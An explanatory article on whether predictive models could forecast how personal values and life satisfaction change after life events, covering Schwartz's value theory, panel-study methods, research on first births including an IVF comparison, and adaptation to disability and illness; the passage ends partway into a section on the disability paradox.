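# Can Predictive Models Forecast How People's Values Change After Life Events?

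## What a forecast of changed values would have to predict

Personal values are the broad goals that a person holds important across situations, such as security, independence or the welfare of others. Surveys that question the same people for a decade or more have shown that these priorities keep changing after the mid-twenties, the age by which psychologists long assumed they settled. Some studies find shifts around particular events, such as a birth, an illness, a move abroad or a death. Statistical and AI models now predict many things about people's lives, which raises the question of whether a model could also predict how such an event would change someone's values.

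Take a woman of 31, Anna, who is deciding whether to have a child. She might want four different predictions:

1. Which events will happen. Will she conceive if she tries? Will she and her partner still be together in ten years?
2. How satisfied she will be. Life satisfaction is a person's overall rating of their life, usually on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. What she will value. Will security matter more to her at 36 than it does now, and adventure less?
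4. Whether she will endorse the choice afterwards, in the sense that she would make it again.

These are easy to confuse, and a good forecast of one may not help predict the others. Anna could end up half a point less satisfied and care far more about tradition than before, yet be very glad she had the child. She could also regret having the child even if her satisfaction and values stayed the same. Endorsement differs from the other three because Anna will judge the choice by the values she has then, which the child may have changed. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls a choice transformative when the chooser cannot fully imagine its outcome beforehand and it may change her core preferences.

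To help Anna decide whether to have a child, a model has to forecast her satisfaction and values both with and without one. Only one of these forecasts can ever be checked, because she will live only one of the two outcomes. Many of the methods in this field are designed to work around the missing outcome.

### Schwartz's ten values

Most research on value change uses the theory of Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Basic Human Values*, he defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. He derives ten values from people's biological needs, the needs of social interaction and what groups need to survive.

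| Broad group | Value | What it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by society's standards |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, control over people and resources |
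| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |

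The table's rows follow the circle in which Schwartz arranges the values, so universalism at the bottom sits next to self-direction at the top. Neighbouring values share a motive, and values on opposite sides conflict. For example, someone who pursues novelty tends to undermine time-honoured customs. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. In *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the same circle into 19 narrower values, but the long Dutch and German panels don't measure values in that much detail.

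Because of the circle, a forecaster should expect a change in one value to come with changes in others. If having a child makes Anna care more about security, then conformity and tradition should also rise a little, and stimulation and self-direction should fall. If a study finds that security and stimulation both rise while conformity falls, the result is either unusual or noise.

The theory also offers a reason why events should change values. According to Schwartz, people usually give more importance to goals that their circumstances let them reach and less to those that their circumstances block. Dependent children make risky activities harder, so parents should come to care less about stimulation. Security and power, however, gain importance when people lack them. So having a child might lead a parent with a shaky income to value security more, but barely change how much a financially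 comfortable parent values it.

Researchers mostly measure values with two questionnaires. The Schwartz Value Survey lists 56 or 57 items, and respondents rate each "as a guiding principle in MY life" from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes 40 people without mentioning values, including one who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and respondents rate how much each person is like them. The European Social Survey uses a 21-item version. Researchers average the items that belong to each value, then usually subtract the person's average across all items, because some people rate everything as important and the theory is about priorities. After this subtraction, a person's score on one value can't rise without others falling.

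Values differ from attitudes, life goals, personality traits and life satisfaction. An attitude is a view of a particular thing, such as Anna's view of parental leave. A life goal is a concrete aim, such as owning a house or having children. A personality trait describes how someone tends to behave, and Schwartz points out that a person can prize creativity without being creative. Life satisfaction is a person's judgment of how well their life is going, which doesn't show what they consider important. *From Affect to Values*, a study of how feelings might shape values, describes the existing findings on well-being and values as mixed, so a forecaster can't infer one from the other.

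### Isolating the effect of an event

A panel study questions the same people repeatedly over years, so it catches some of them before and after they have a child. Suppose the women who become mothers rate security at 4.5 two years before the birth and 4.9 two years after it. Women of the same age who stay childless go from 4.1 to 4.3 over the same four years. (The numbers are invented.)

The two groups differed by 0.6 at the end, but 0.4 of that gap was there at the start. This is selection, meaning that people who undergo an event already differed from those who don't. Comparing the groups only at the end could therefore overstate the effect of motherhood. Following only the mothers could also overstate it, because the childless women showed a rise of 0.2 without a birth, compared with the mothers' 0.4. The estimated effect of the birth is the difference between these rises, 0.2.

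Even this figure assumes that the mothers' values would have changed at the same pace as the others' if they had stayed childless, which nobody can check directly. Women about to start a family may have been settling down faster anyway. Selection is a serious problem in studying values because, as Schwartz notes, they influence which jobs, friends and partners people choose, and even whether people move to a country with a different political system. Those circumstances then affect people's values.

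Anticipation causes a different problem. A couple planning to have a child may move house and sell their motorbike a year before the birth. If the "before" interview falls in that year, it already captures part of the change, so the estimate is too small. Researchers can use an earlier interview as the baseline, but that leaves more time between the two measurements for unrelated events to affect people's values.

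These choices may explain some of the disagreement in related research on personality traits. *Life events and personality trait change* (Haehner, Krämer and colleagues, 2025) lists the control of confounders and the handling of time among the weaknesses of earlier reviews, and reanalyses seven panels with 196,256 people to address them. *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* (Oeltjen and Kandler, 2026) found, in 623 people followed over three waves, that the effects depended on age, gender, how people perceived the event and how long ago it had happened, among other things. Research on values relies on the same designs and has fewer long panels.

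### How large a change is

Whether 0.2 points is a lot depends on how much people differ to begin with, which the standard deviation measures. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. If four people rate security 3, 3, 5 and 5, the mean is 4, everyone is one point from it, and the standard deviation is 1. An effect size divides the change by the standard deviation, so a rise of 0.2 points here is an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If the four had answered 2, 2, 6 and 6, the standard deviation would be 2 and the same rise would be an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. On a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations takes a person from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) combines studies of value change in a meta-analysis.

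An average effect, the mean change that an event causes in a group, can hide how individuals change. If four new parents change their security ratings by −2, 0, 0 and +2, the average effect is zero. A model that predicts no change for each parent would get the average right but be wrong for two of the four parents.

R squared, or variance explained, measures this by comparing a model's squared errors with those from always guessing the average. Guessing zero, the average change for the four parents, gives squared errors of 4, 0, 0 and 4, a total of 8. A model that predicts −1, 0, 0 and +1 misses by one point twice, so its squared errors total 2. Its R squared is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75, which means it explains 75% of the variance in how the parents changed.

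Real figures are nowhere near that. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025) tried to estimate people's ages from their values, using the answers of 80,814 people who had taken an online quiz to learn which Star Wars character they resembled. The four broad groups of values explained 4% of the variance in age, the ten values about 10%, and the 20 separate questionnaire items 12%. With all 20 items, the models picked the older of two random people about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They reached 70% only for pairs more than 20 years apart. Each person was measured only once, so the results show how values differ between ages, not how anyone changed, but they give a sense of how accurate predictions are with an R squared of 0.12.

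A group's average can also stay the same while its members change rank. For example, the average rating for security doesn't change if the highest and lowest scorers swap ratings. The order can likewise stay the same while the average changes, as when everyone's rating rises by one point. Researchers measure how stable the order is with a correlation between earlier and later scores, which is 1 when everyone keeps their rank and around 0 when the later order is unrelated to the earlier one.

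Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, tracked the values of 1,599 members of a Dutch panel who answered seven times between 2008 and 2020. Average conformity did not change in any generation, yet people's conformity scores in 2008 and 2020 correlated at only 0.43. The mean correlation across nine values was 0.44.

Most of this apparent change is probably noise from short questionnaires. The correlation was already down to 0.53 between 2008 and 2009, and it is hard to believe that so many people rearranged their priorities in a year. The further drop from 0.53 to 0.44 over the next eleven years is a better guide to slow, real change. Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of the nine values at the start and end of the study. Those rankings correlated at 0.61 on average, and at 0.48 among the Millennials,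 who were about 21 on average at the start and then went through the years when many people have their first child.

### Values drift without any particular event

In the invented example, the childless women's values moved by 0.2 points, and real panels show this kind of drift. Smallenbroek and Stanciu's *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* estimated how fast values changed between 2008 and 2019 among 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 from the same Dutch panel. Universalism rose by about 0.02 standard deviations a year, while stimulation and achievement each fell by about 0.015. Conformity rose among younger adults and fell among older ones, so its average hardly changed.

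Over the five years from Anna's 31st birthday to her 36th, this slow drift of 0.02 standard deviations a year adds up to 0.1, even without a baby. A before-and-after study without a comparison group would count that change as an effect of motherhood.

The rise in universalism appears only after each person's own average rating is subtracted. In the raw ratings, the Dutch adults' scores for universalism stayed flat while their scores for the other six values in the study fell slightly. Smallenbroek and Stanciu could reconstruct only seven of Schwartz's ten values from the survey's older questionnaire, so conformity is the only conservation value they could follow. Leijen and colleagues built their scales differently and did include security, which rose in every generation but the oldest.

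Individuals also differ a good deal from the average. Age, gender, birth cohort, time and the state of the economy together explained from 0.4% of the variance for self-direction to 5.7% for universalism. Smallenbroek and Stanciu remark that some people change twice as fast as the average and others not at all. In their estimates, individual rates of change in universalism had a mean of 0.021 a year and a standard deviation of 0.042. If the rates follow a bell curve, as such models assume, nearly a third of people were moving away from universalism while the average rose.

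The two Dutch teams disagree about why older and younger people differ. Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute the differences mostly to age, while Leijen and colleagues attribute them mostly to generation. Neither team can settle this with its data, because age is the calendar year minus the year of birth, so no survey can vary one of the three while holding the other two constant. The dispute matters less for Anna than it might seem, since both teams find that younger adults change as they get older.

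Values drifted similarly in Germany over longer periods. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues) followed 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers from an average age of 28 to 46. Their conservation values rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale, a bit under 0.4 standard deviations. In a national panel of 7,833 people, conservation also rose between the early twenties and the mid-forties, and self-enhancement fell.

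The national result needs careful interpretation because that panel measures "conservation" with two life goals, a happy partnership and having children. Smallenbroek and colleagues tested the items on a separate sample of 1,027 people and found that they fell in the correct quarter of Schwartz's circle. But the items are nearly useless as a measure of values in studies of parenthood. A mother may rate having children as more important than she did before she had one because she has moved towards security and tradition, or just because she is fond of her child.

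The activists answered a proper values questionnaire, but their case raises a different difficulty. At the start 19% of them had children, and by the end 63% did. Some of the change that looks like an effect of ageing may therefore be an effect of having children. A researcher who subtracts the whole population's average change from the mothers' change would also subtract part of that effect. The mothers have to be compared with childless people of the same age, who by 46 are themselves a rather distinctive group.

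## Becoming a parent

Few researchers have used a proper values questionnaire to test Schwartz's prediction that having a first child pushes people towards conservation values. Pop and David included births among the life events in their meta-analysis of 35 studies, but their tables give no figure for births. The tables omit non-significant results and any event with fewer than two studies for a given group of values, so for each group, births must have had either a non-significant result or too few studies.

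### Changes in values and attitudes

Lönnqvist, Leikas and Verkasalo tested the prediction most directly in 2018, and found that new mothers' priorities shift towards conservation values. According to *How Your Values Change Over a Lifetime*, an article by Sociotype, a website that offers a values test, they compared Finnish mothers with other Finnish women in the European Social Survey. They also followed Finnish couples from the start of pregnancy to three months after the birth. The shift appeared in both sets of data. The women who moved towards security and conformity were those who had cared relatively strongly about self-direction and stimulation. Sociotype doesn't say how many couples took part or how large the shift was.

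Three months is also very early, so a mother's priorities may reflect the demands of a newborn more than any lasting change. Couples who are already expecting may have started to change before the first interview.

The finding about which women changed also calls for caution. People who score unusually high on a noisy questionnaire tend to score lower the next time even if nothing about them has changed (regression to the mean). So women who start out very open to change should look a little less open a year later, with or without a baby. To show that having a baby matters, a researcher has to compare new mothers with women who were equally open at the start but didn't have a baby.

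A British study, *Entry into Parenthood and Gender Role Attitudes* (Grinza, Devicienti and colleagues, 2020), made this kind of comparison for attitudes rather than values. It used two interviews, two years apart, with 3,892 people aged 16 to 50 who had no children at the first. By the second, 227 women and 155 men had become parents. Everyone rated four statements about men, women and work, including that family life suffers when the woman has a full-time job. Total scores range from 4, the most traditional, to 20.

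New mothers' average fell from 14.74 to 14.08, while the average for women who stayed childless went from 14.88 to 14.90. After adjusting for changes in age, education, marital status, location and religion, Grinza and colleagues estimated that motherhood moved women 0.665 points in the traditional direction. The effect would be about this size if two in three new mothers moved one step on one of the four statements and nobody else moved. The estimate for men was 0.274 points in the same direction, too small to distinguish from zero.

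Women who had scored at least 16 before the birth, whom Grinza and colleagues call progressive, moved 1.211 points towards traditional views, more than the average. Neither mothers nor fathers who had scored below 16 changed significantly. Regression to the mean can't easily explain the progressive mothers' shift, because they were compared with equally progressive childless women, whose scores should have fallen for the same reason. But only 43% of the women in the sample were progressive, so this estimate probably rests on about a hundred new mothers.

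Mothers' circumstances after the birth also mattered. Progressive mothers who had no childcare from anyone outside the couple moved 1.265 points further than those who had some. Progressive mothers who went into full-time unpaid care moved 2.580 points further than those who didn't. Grinza and colleagues suggest that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs contradict their behaviour, and adjust the beliefs if they can't change the behaviour. A woman who thinks mothers should work full-time but can't find a nursery place may come to think that part-time work is better for families.

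The causation could also run the other way, since a woman whose views have changed may choose to stay at home. To check this, Grinza and colleagues compared districts with more and less traditional attitudes. After a birth, progressive women's views shifted by 1.858 points in traditional districts and 0.761 points in less traditional ones. The pattern held when the researchers used addresses from before the birth. This supports the idea that surroundings contribute to the change, although people choose where to live.

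If these results hold up, a model that applied the average of 0.665 to every woman would be wrong about nearly all of them, predicting too little change for the progressive women and too much for the others. It would also have trouble predicting change in other countries. Grinza and colleagues describe an Australian panel in which men and women both became more traditional, by similar amounts, and an American one in which unmarried mothers became more egalitarian. The partner may matter as well. *Parenthood linked to shifts in gender ideology, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports on research in which women's views shifted more if their husbands already held traditional views and contributed more of the income.

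Broader life goals seem to change less than views on working mothers, which are closely tied to a new parent's daily life. In *Stability and change in major life goals during the transition to parenthood*, Caroline Wehner and colleagues measured six kinds of life goal (achievement, power, variation, affiliation, altruism and intimacy) at two points in time among 248 parents and 294 childless people in relationships. People largely kept their rank within the group and their own ordering of the six goals, and the averages hardly changed.

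Wehner and colleagues did find selection, meaning that women who became mothers already differed in their values from those who did not. Women without children cared more about achievement and variation than mothers did. *Mothers are less likely to endorse status related life goals* (Ellwood, 2021) reports that future mothers were already less interested in status before their first child was born. Comparing mothers with childless women only once would therefore have suggested that motherhood reduces ambition. The European Social Survey half of the Finnish study has the same problem, so the three-month follow-up is better evidence that motherhood itself changes values.

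### Caring about the planet

Many people expect that having a child makes parents care more about the environment, because their child will have to live in it. Researchers call this the legacy hypothesis. In Schwartz's terms, it predicts a rise in the part of universalism that concerns nature. It is a good test of whether plausible stories can forecast value change, because it is very plausible and large panel surveys have included the relevant questions for years.

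In *Does having children increase environmental concern?*, Milfont, Poortinga and Sibley used seven yearly waves of a New Zealand panel, from 2009 to 2015, with 23,027 people and 1,522 births. They looked at six measures, including belief that climate change is real and willingness to accept a lower standard of living to protect the environment. The estimated jumps after a birth were all smaller than 0.1 standard deviations, and none differed significantly from zero. First-time parents seemed to become slightly more convinced that climate change is real, by 0.092 standard deviations, but this was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Only about 400 of the births were first births, and an effect of nearly 0.2 standard deviations remains possible for one of the six measures.

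*The impact of parenthood on environmental attitudes and behaviour*, an earlier study by Thomas and colleagues, found something similar in a British panel of 18,176 people interviewed twice. Parents did slightly fewer environmentally friendly things after a birth. Only those who had already been very concerned about the environment had a slightly stronger desire to live sustainably after their first child.

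The longest follow-up is a German study, *From parenthood to planet care?* (Zoch and Kapelle, 2025), which analysed data on 12,198 people and 3,746 first or second births between 1984 and 2020, from more than two years before the birth to ten years after it. The share who were "very concerned" about the environment or the climate fell by up to two percentage points around the birth and ended up at most one point higher, and these changes were smaller than 0.05 standard deviations. Ten years should be long enough for the exhaustion of the first months to wear off and for any wish to protect the environment for their children to show.

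Zoch and Kapelle also found that the small average change combined opposite changes in men and women. Fathers worried less about environmental protection until the child was about three, while mothers worried a little more. Mothers' concern about climate change fell, while fathers' rose. Both patterns could be real, but it is hard to think of a change in values that would make a mother worry more about the environment and less about the climate. The climate question was only asked from 2009, so the two results also come from different years and partly different people.

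### Life satisfaction around a first birth

Researchers have studied how having children affects life satisfaction far more than how it affects values. Huebener and Odermatt (2025) review the research on satisfaction in *The Wished-For Children* before presenting their own study. In panel studies that follow people through a first birth, life satisfaction usually rises around the birth and then returns to roughly its earlier level, a pattern called adaptation. The rise tends to be somewhat larger for mothers than for fathers, and larger for people who have their first child later.

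In some panels, parents' satisfaction ends up lower than it started. *Rational transformative decision-making*, a philosophical article on choices like Anna's, cites two of them. It reports that in a British panel from 1996 to 2006, women's satisfaction rose in the year before the birth, while men's did not. By the time the child was two, both sexes were below their earlier level, and they still were after five years or more. A German panel from 1984 to 2003 showed a similar decline once the child was two or three.

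Studies using other methods reach different conclusions. Comparisons of parents with childless adults at a single point in time mostly find that parents are equally or less satisfied. Studies that match future parents with similar people who stay childless have found lasting gains, for mothers in Germany and especially for men in Britain. Research on mental health and antidepressant prescriptions points to harm, particularly for mothers. The findings differ partly because researchers measure different things, and a parent can rate life as a whole highly while sleeping badly and feeling anxious. But even the studies of life satisfaction disagree with one another.

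One reason is that first births cluster with other happy events. Couples often move in together, marry and have a baby within a few years. Suppose Anna rates her life at 7.0 when she is single. Living with her partner and then marrying lift her to 7.6 in the year before the birth, and over the next three years the novelty wears off and she drifts back to 7.0. Suppose also that the baby has no effect on her rating whatsoever. (The numbers are invented.)

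Comparing Anna's score in the year before the birth with her score when the child is three makes parenthood appear to lower it by 0.6 points. If the baseline is instead her single years and she is interviewed soon after the birth, parenthood appears to raise her score by about half a point. Both comparisons attribute to the child a change that came from her relationship.

Researchers can reduce confounding by jointly estimating the effects of moving in together, marriage and birth. Huebener and Odermatt cite Krämer and colleagues (2023) for evidence that such observable events confound estimates around a first birth. But adjusting for these events doesn't remove other sources of confounding. Couples also time births by things that surveys rarely record, such as how secure the relationship feels or where a career is heading, and happier couples are more likely to have children.

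### Comparing people who had IVF

Huebener and Odermatt try to get around this by studying people who all tried very hard to have a child through IVF, in which doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. IVF often fails for biological reasons that nobody controls. If failure is close to random, then people whose treatment didn't lead to a child show how the parents' lives would have gone without one.

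Huebener and Odermatt used data from a German family panel that recruited about 38,000 people starting in 2021. They found 722 who had undergone IVF or a closely related treatment, and used their answers from 2021 and 2022. Many people answered twice, so there were 1,174 observations, 697 from women and 477 from men. Around a third of the women and somewhat fewer of the men had no biological child. The table shows how parents differed from the childless after adjusting for age, education, location, religion and a few other characteristics. Estimates in brackets can't be distinguished from zero.

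| Outcome | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | (+0.135) | +0.561 |
| Satisfaction with the relationship, 0 to 10 | −0.608 | (−0.242) |
| Hours of paid work a week | −12.3 | (−0.6) |
| Share of seven household tasks done mainly or only by the respondent | +8.9 points | (+0.4 points) |
| Says they do much more than their fair share of all work | +8.1 points | (+0.9 points) |

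The men's gain in life satisfaction is about 0.35 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.182 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9 points. For women the interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.45, so the data are compatible with a small loss, no effect, or a gain nearly as large as the men's. The estimated gap between the sexes is 0.424 points, but the true gap could plausibly be close to zero.

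Results by the age of the oldest child are more informative for women. Mothers were more satisfied than childless women in the first year after the birth, but the difference was close to zero after that. Fathers stayed more satisfied until the child was about nine. These are different parents with children of different ages, so no individual parent was observed adapting. Still, the mothers' pattern looks a lot like the one in panels that follow the same women over time.

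Huebener and Odermatt suspect that the division of work explains part of the difference between mothers and fathers. Mothers did much less paid work and more housework, argued with their partners more about housework, and were less satisfied with the arrangement. Mothers' attitudes became more traditional in the British data, but the German mothers' beliefs don't seem to have adjusted to their circumstances enough to prevent this dissatisfaction, at least in this sample.

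### Was it really a lottery?

The comparison depends on treatment success being as good as random, and there are several reasons to doubt that it is. One is that success falls with age. In German registry data, 32% of embryo transfers led to a birth among women aged 30 to 34, compared with 8% among women aged 41 to 44. Huebener and Odermatt adjust for age, so this problem is easier to deal with than the others.

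Persistence is harder to account for. Between 70 and 80% of women become pregnant after four or more treatments, so couples who keep going are more likely to have a child. Continuing takes money, a strong wish for a child and a relationship that can stand the strain. Some couples stop because of stress and arguments. If these couples were already less happy, that would explain part of the childless group's lower satisfaction, and the benefit of having a child would look larger than it is.

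The survey recorded whether people had ever had IVF and whether they had a biological child, but not whether the IVF produced that child. So a woman who conceived naturally at 30, and whose IVF failed when she tried for a second child at 38, counts as a parent. Danish researchers with access to treatment registers were able to use the outcome of the first attempt, which is much closer to random because it doesn't depend on how long a couple persists. But their data covered work and earnings, not satisfaction.

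Huebener and Odermatt found that women with and without children were similar in the background characteristics measured, apart from small differences in city living and migration background. The men differed somewhat more, but adjusting for the main control variables removed the difference. The results barely changed when the researchers excluded parents of twins or adopted children, or added more details about people's own parents. A statistical test suggested that unmeasured differences would have to matter at least as much as the measured ones to eliminate the main effects.

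These checks are reassuring about education and family background, but less so about the most obvious alternative explanation, that the future parents were more satisfied to begin with. Surveys from 2021 and 2022 can't show how satisfied someone was before a treatment in 2014. A panel study that recorded life satisfaction before the first attempt and then followed both groups would largely resolve this question.

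Disappointment is a separate problem, which would remain even if treatment success were perfectly random. The childless people in this study wanted a child badly enough to go through IVF, and didn't get one. Suppose a man would rate his life at 7.2 if he had never wanted children, 7.5 as a father, and 6.9 after failed treatment. The IVF comparison would give an effect of 0.6, half of which would be due to disappointment.

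Huebener and Odermatt acknowledge that they can't separate the two, and say it is debatable whether to call this a bias or part of the effect. The answer depends on who is using the estimate. A couple about to start treatment should include the disappointment, because their treatment may fail. Anna is still deciding whether she wants a child. If she decides against it, she won't have tried for years and failed, so the estimate is probably too high for her.

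This affects the women's result more than the men's. A man in Anna's position could subtract a fair amount for disappointment from 0.561 and still expect a gain, but the women's estimate is 0.135, so subtracting even a modest amount would make it negative. Huebener and Odermatt also note that parents who struggled to have a child may value it unusually highly, which would make the effect larger than for other parents. Bias is less likely to explain the absence of a lasting gain for mothers than the gain for fathers, since most of the likely biases would overstate the benefit of having children.

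### Who gains and who regrets it

A person's family orientation, meaning how central they expect children and family life to be, helps predict whether they will become a parent, and it seems likely to help predict whether they will gain from parenthood. In *Transition to Parenthood*, Tran, Ivanova and colleagues followed 6,850 people in a German panel for up to 11 years, during which 1,196 became parents. Those who expected greater rewards and lower costs from having children were more likely to have them. Together with Wehner and colleagues' finding about earlier goals, this means the average parent in any survey leaned towards parenthood beforehand.

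If Anna is ambivalent, the averages describe people who were keener on children than she is and who may have had less to lose in achievement and variety. Her result could be worse than theirs, or better if people who expect little are pleasantly surprised. To find out, researchers would have to compare changes in satisfaction between parents and non-parents who were equally keen on having children at the start. The British matching study by Balbo and Arpino, mentioned earlier, took this approach and found positive effects, especially for men.

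Practically everyone in the IVF study wanted a child, yet after the first year the mothers were no more satisfied than the childless women. So a strong wish for a child doesn't guarantee a lasting rise in a woman's life satisfaction. It may still protect her from a fall, but the study can't test this because it includes nobody who was indifferent to having a child. Other research that Huebener and Odermatt review suggests that social relationships and support after the birth also make a difference.

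Surveys of parental regret come closer to answering another of Anna's questions, whether she would endorse her choice afterwards. They typically ask parents whether they would have children again if they could go back. Many of the German mothers who thought they did too much of the work might still say yes.

Such surveys may underreport regret, because parents can find it painful or shameful to admit. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't distinguish between different regrets. Someone can adore their daughter but regret having her at 22, or with a particular man. And people who doubted that they wanted children are underrepresented among parents, so if, hypothetically, 10% of parents reported regret, the risk for an ambivalent person might be well above 10%.

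The harder problem is that having a child may have changed the values parents use to judge their decision. Low regret could mean that people chose well, or that parents come to value what they have and would have been just as content without children. Asking childless people about regret doesn't solve this, because their answers could be explained in the same two ways. The question of which of Anna's two possible selves should decide is philosophical and can't be resolved with a regret survey.

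### What Anna could learn from the averages

The IVF study suggests that having a child would raise Anna's life satisfaction by about 0.1 points, and probably less after allowing for disappointment. This does little to narrow down how satisfied she would be. If satisfaction follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen mother from the study would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen childless woman about 52% of the time. For a father and a childless man, the figure would be about 60%. Neither figure is the chance that a particular person gains from having a child, because large gains and large losses may cancel out in the average.

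The best guess is that her values will move modestly towards conservation, but there is no reliable estimate of how much or for how long. She probably shouldn't expect to become more of an environmentalist. She has more reason than most women to expect her views to shift if she holds progressive views about work and family and lives somewhere with traditional views and little childcare.

Anna could also use the research to decide what to find out before she chooses. She can't look up how motherhood would affect her, but she can check whether she could get a nursery place and ask her partner whether he would cut his hours. The British and German results both suggest that arrangements like these are linked to how mothers change, although neither study shows that a better arrangement would make a woman more satisfied or help her keep her old views.

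## Becoming disabled or seriously ill

Hardly anyone chooses to become disabled, so studies of disability avoid one kind of selection found in studies of parenthood, where people who have a child usually wanted one. Researchers still need to know how people felt beforehand. The most famous study of the subject, *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), measured everyone only once. The psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and a comparison group of 22. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the comparison group at 3.82 and the paralysed people at 2.96.

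*Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2007) points out that the paralysed group was significantly less happy than the comparison group. The lottery winners were slightly happier than the comparison group, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. People were surprised by how small these gaps were, and writers often incorrectly cite the results as proof that paralysed people end up as happy as everyone else.

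The study also couldn't show adaptation, because nobody had asked the 29 how happy they were before their accidents. Looking back, they rated their past happiness at 4.41, while the comparison group rated its own at 3.32. Unusually happy people probably aren't more likely to have accidents, so their injuries had more likely made the past look better to them. According to a chapter from Replication Index (2026), adaptation theory became popular because it seemed to explain why many people with objectively good lives find it hard to be happy.

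### How far people recover

The psychologist Richard Lucas published a much better test in 2007, using panels from Germany and Britain. The German panel included 679 people who acquired a long-term disability, with an average of about seven years of answers before it and seven after. The British panel included 272 such people, with about three and a half years before and five after. Their happiness fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little. If happiness follows a bell curve, a person who starts in the middle of the population would drop to about the 34th percentile with the smaller fall and the 10th with the larger.

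Oswald and Powdthavee analysed the same two panels and found considerably more adaptation. They counted anyone who said they were too sick or disabled to work as disabled. Those who could still do housework, climb stairs, dress and walk for ten minutes counted as moderately disabled, and the rest as severely disabled. In the British data, moderate disability lowered life satisfaction by about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7 at first, and by 0.2 points among people who had been disabled for three years, which is adaptation of roughly 50%. For severe disability the loss shrank from 0.6 to 0.4 points, or roughly 30%.

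Oswald and Powdthavee think the disagreement probably comes from the statistical method, though they say they can't be certain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that some newly disabled people rated their lives 5.3 before becoming disabled and rate them 4.7 now. Others became disabled three years ago, and their ratings fell from 4.8 to 4.2 but have since risen to 4.4. The people in this second group have each regained a third of what they lost, but anyone who compares the two groups today sees 4.4 against 4.7 and may conclude that disability gets harder to bear with time.

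A fixed-effects model avoids this mistake by comparing each person only with themselves. A random-effects model also uses the differences between people, and Oswald and Powdthavee believe that Lucas's method is closer to a random-effects model. When they ran one, they no longer found adaptation.

Oswald and Powdthavee's own figures are fragile too. Among people who answered in every wave, they estimated adaptation to severe disability at above 60% and couldn't rule out complete adaptation to moderate disability. The raw averages come from only 61 people with five consecutive years of answers around the onset. Their satisfaction fell from 4.8 to 3.7, then rose to 4.1 two years later. Oswald and Powdthavee call their calculations illustrative, which seems right. Still, neither they nor Lucas found that people typically regain all of their satisfaction.

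Newer panel studies suggest that how well people adapt depends largely on whether the disability lasts. Kohler and Vanhoutte (2025), in *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?*, followed more than 3,500 older Europeans who began to have difficulty with at least one basic daily activity, such as dressing or washing. Life satisfaction fell by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and a measure of depression worsened by 0.27. People returned to their earlier well-being if the difficulty was short-lived but adapted much less if it persisted.

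In *Loneliness trajectories surrounding mobility loss*, which used the same European survey, 49% of people with a new mobility limitation no longer reported it two years later. If researchers average these people with those who are still disabled, the recoveries raise the average curve, which then looks just like adaptation. Oswald and Powdthavee tried to avoid this by focusing on people who continued to report a disability, although some of them may have become less disabled.

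Illness produces smaller drops than the disabilities Lucas studied. Stacherl and Sauzet (2023), in *Chronic disease onset and wellbeing development*, followed 3,847 Germans who developed cancer, heart disease, diabetes or a stroke, at an average age of 62. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.18 points on a 0-to-10 scale and then rose by about 0.03 points a year. At that pace it would return to its earlier level in about six years, though Stacherl and Sauzet describe this as little recovery. The estimate has no comparison group, and it leaves out people who died soon after their diagnosis, because everyone needed at least two later interviews. Satisfaction with health fell twice as far as life satisfaction and didn't recover.

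Some diseases are probably worse than this average. *Impact of Incident Parkinson's Disease on Satisfaction With Life* estimates that life satisfaction falls by 0.37 points after the onset of Parkinson's, about twice its estimate for the onset of depression. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.69, so the true effect could be minor or very large. The model also holds depression and general health constant, so it may miss some of the harm that Parkinson's does by worsening them.

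How a disability begins also matters. When Oswald and Powdthavee looked only at the tiny subgroup with lasting disability from accidents, satisfaction fell by nearly two points, and people regained slightly more than half of that within two years. When illness develops gradually, the starting point is harder to identify. The Germans' satisfaction with their health was already declining before the diagnosis, and the British people who became disabled were less satisfied than average beforehand, so a baseline from the year before may be too low.

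A forecaster would do better knowing something about the person's personality. *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* (2011) used personality questionnaires that 307 people had filled in before they became disabled. After four years of disability, moderately agreeable people were 0.32 standard deviations more satisfied with their lives than moderately disagreeable people. This difference is useful but would still leave most of the variation between people unexplained.

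### The disability paradox

Many people with serious disabilities say their quality of life is good, while people without disabilities expect it to be poor. Researchers call this the disability paradox. In a 1978 study that Riis and colleagues describe, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, and healthy people guessed 0.39. Either healthy people underestimate the quality of life on dialysis, or patients overstate it.

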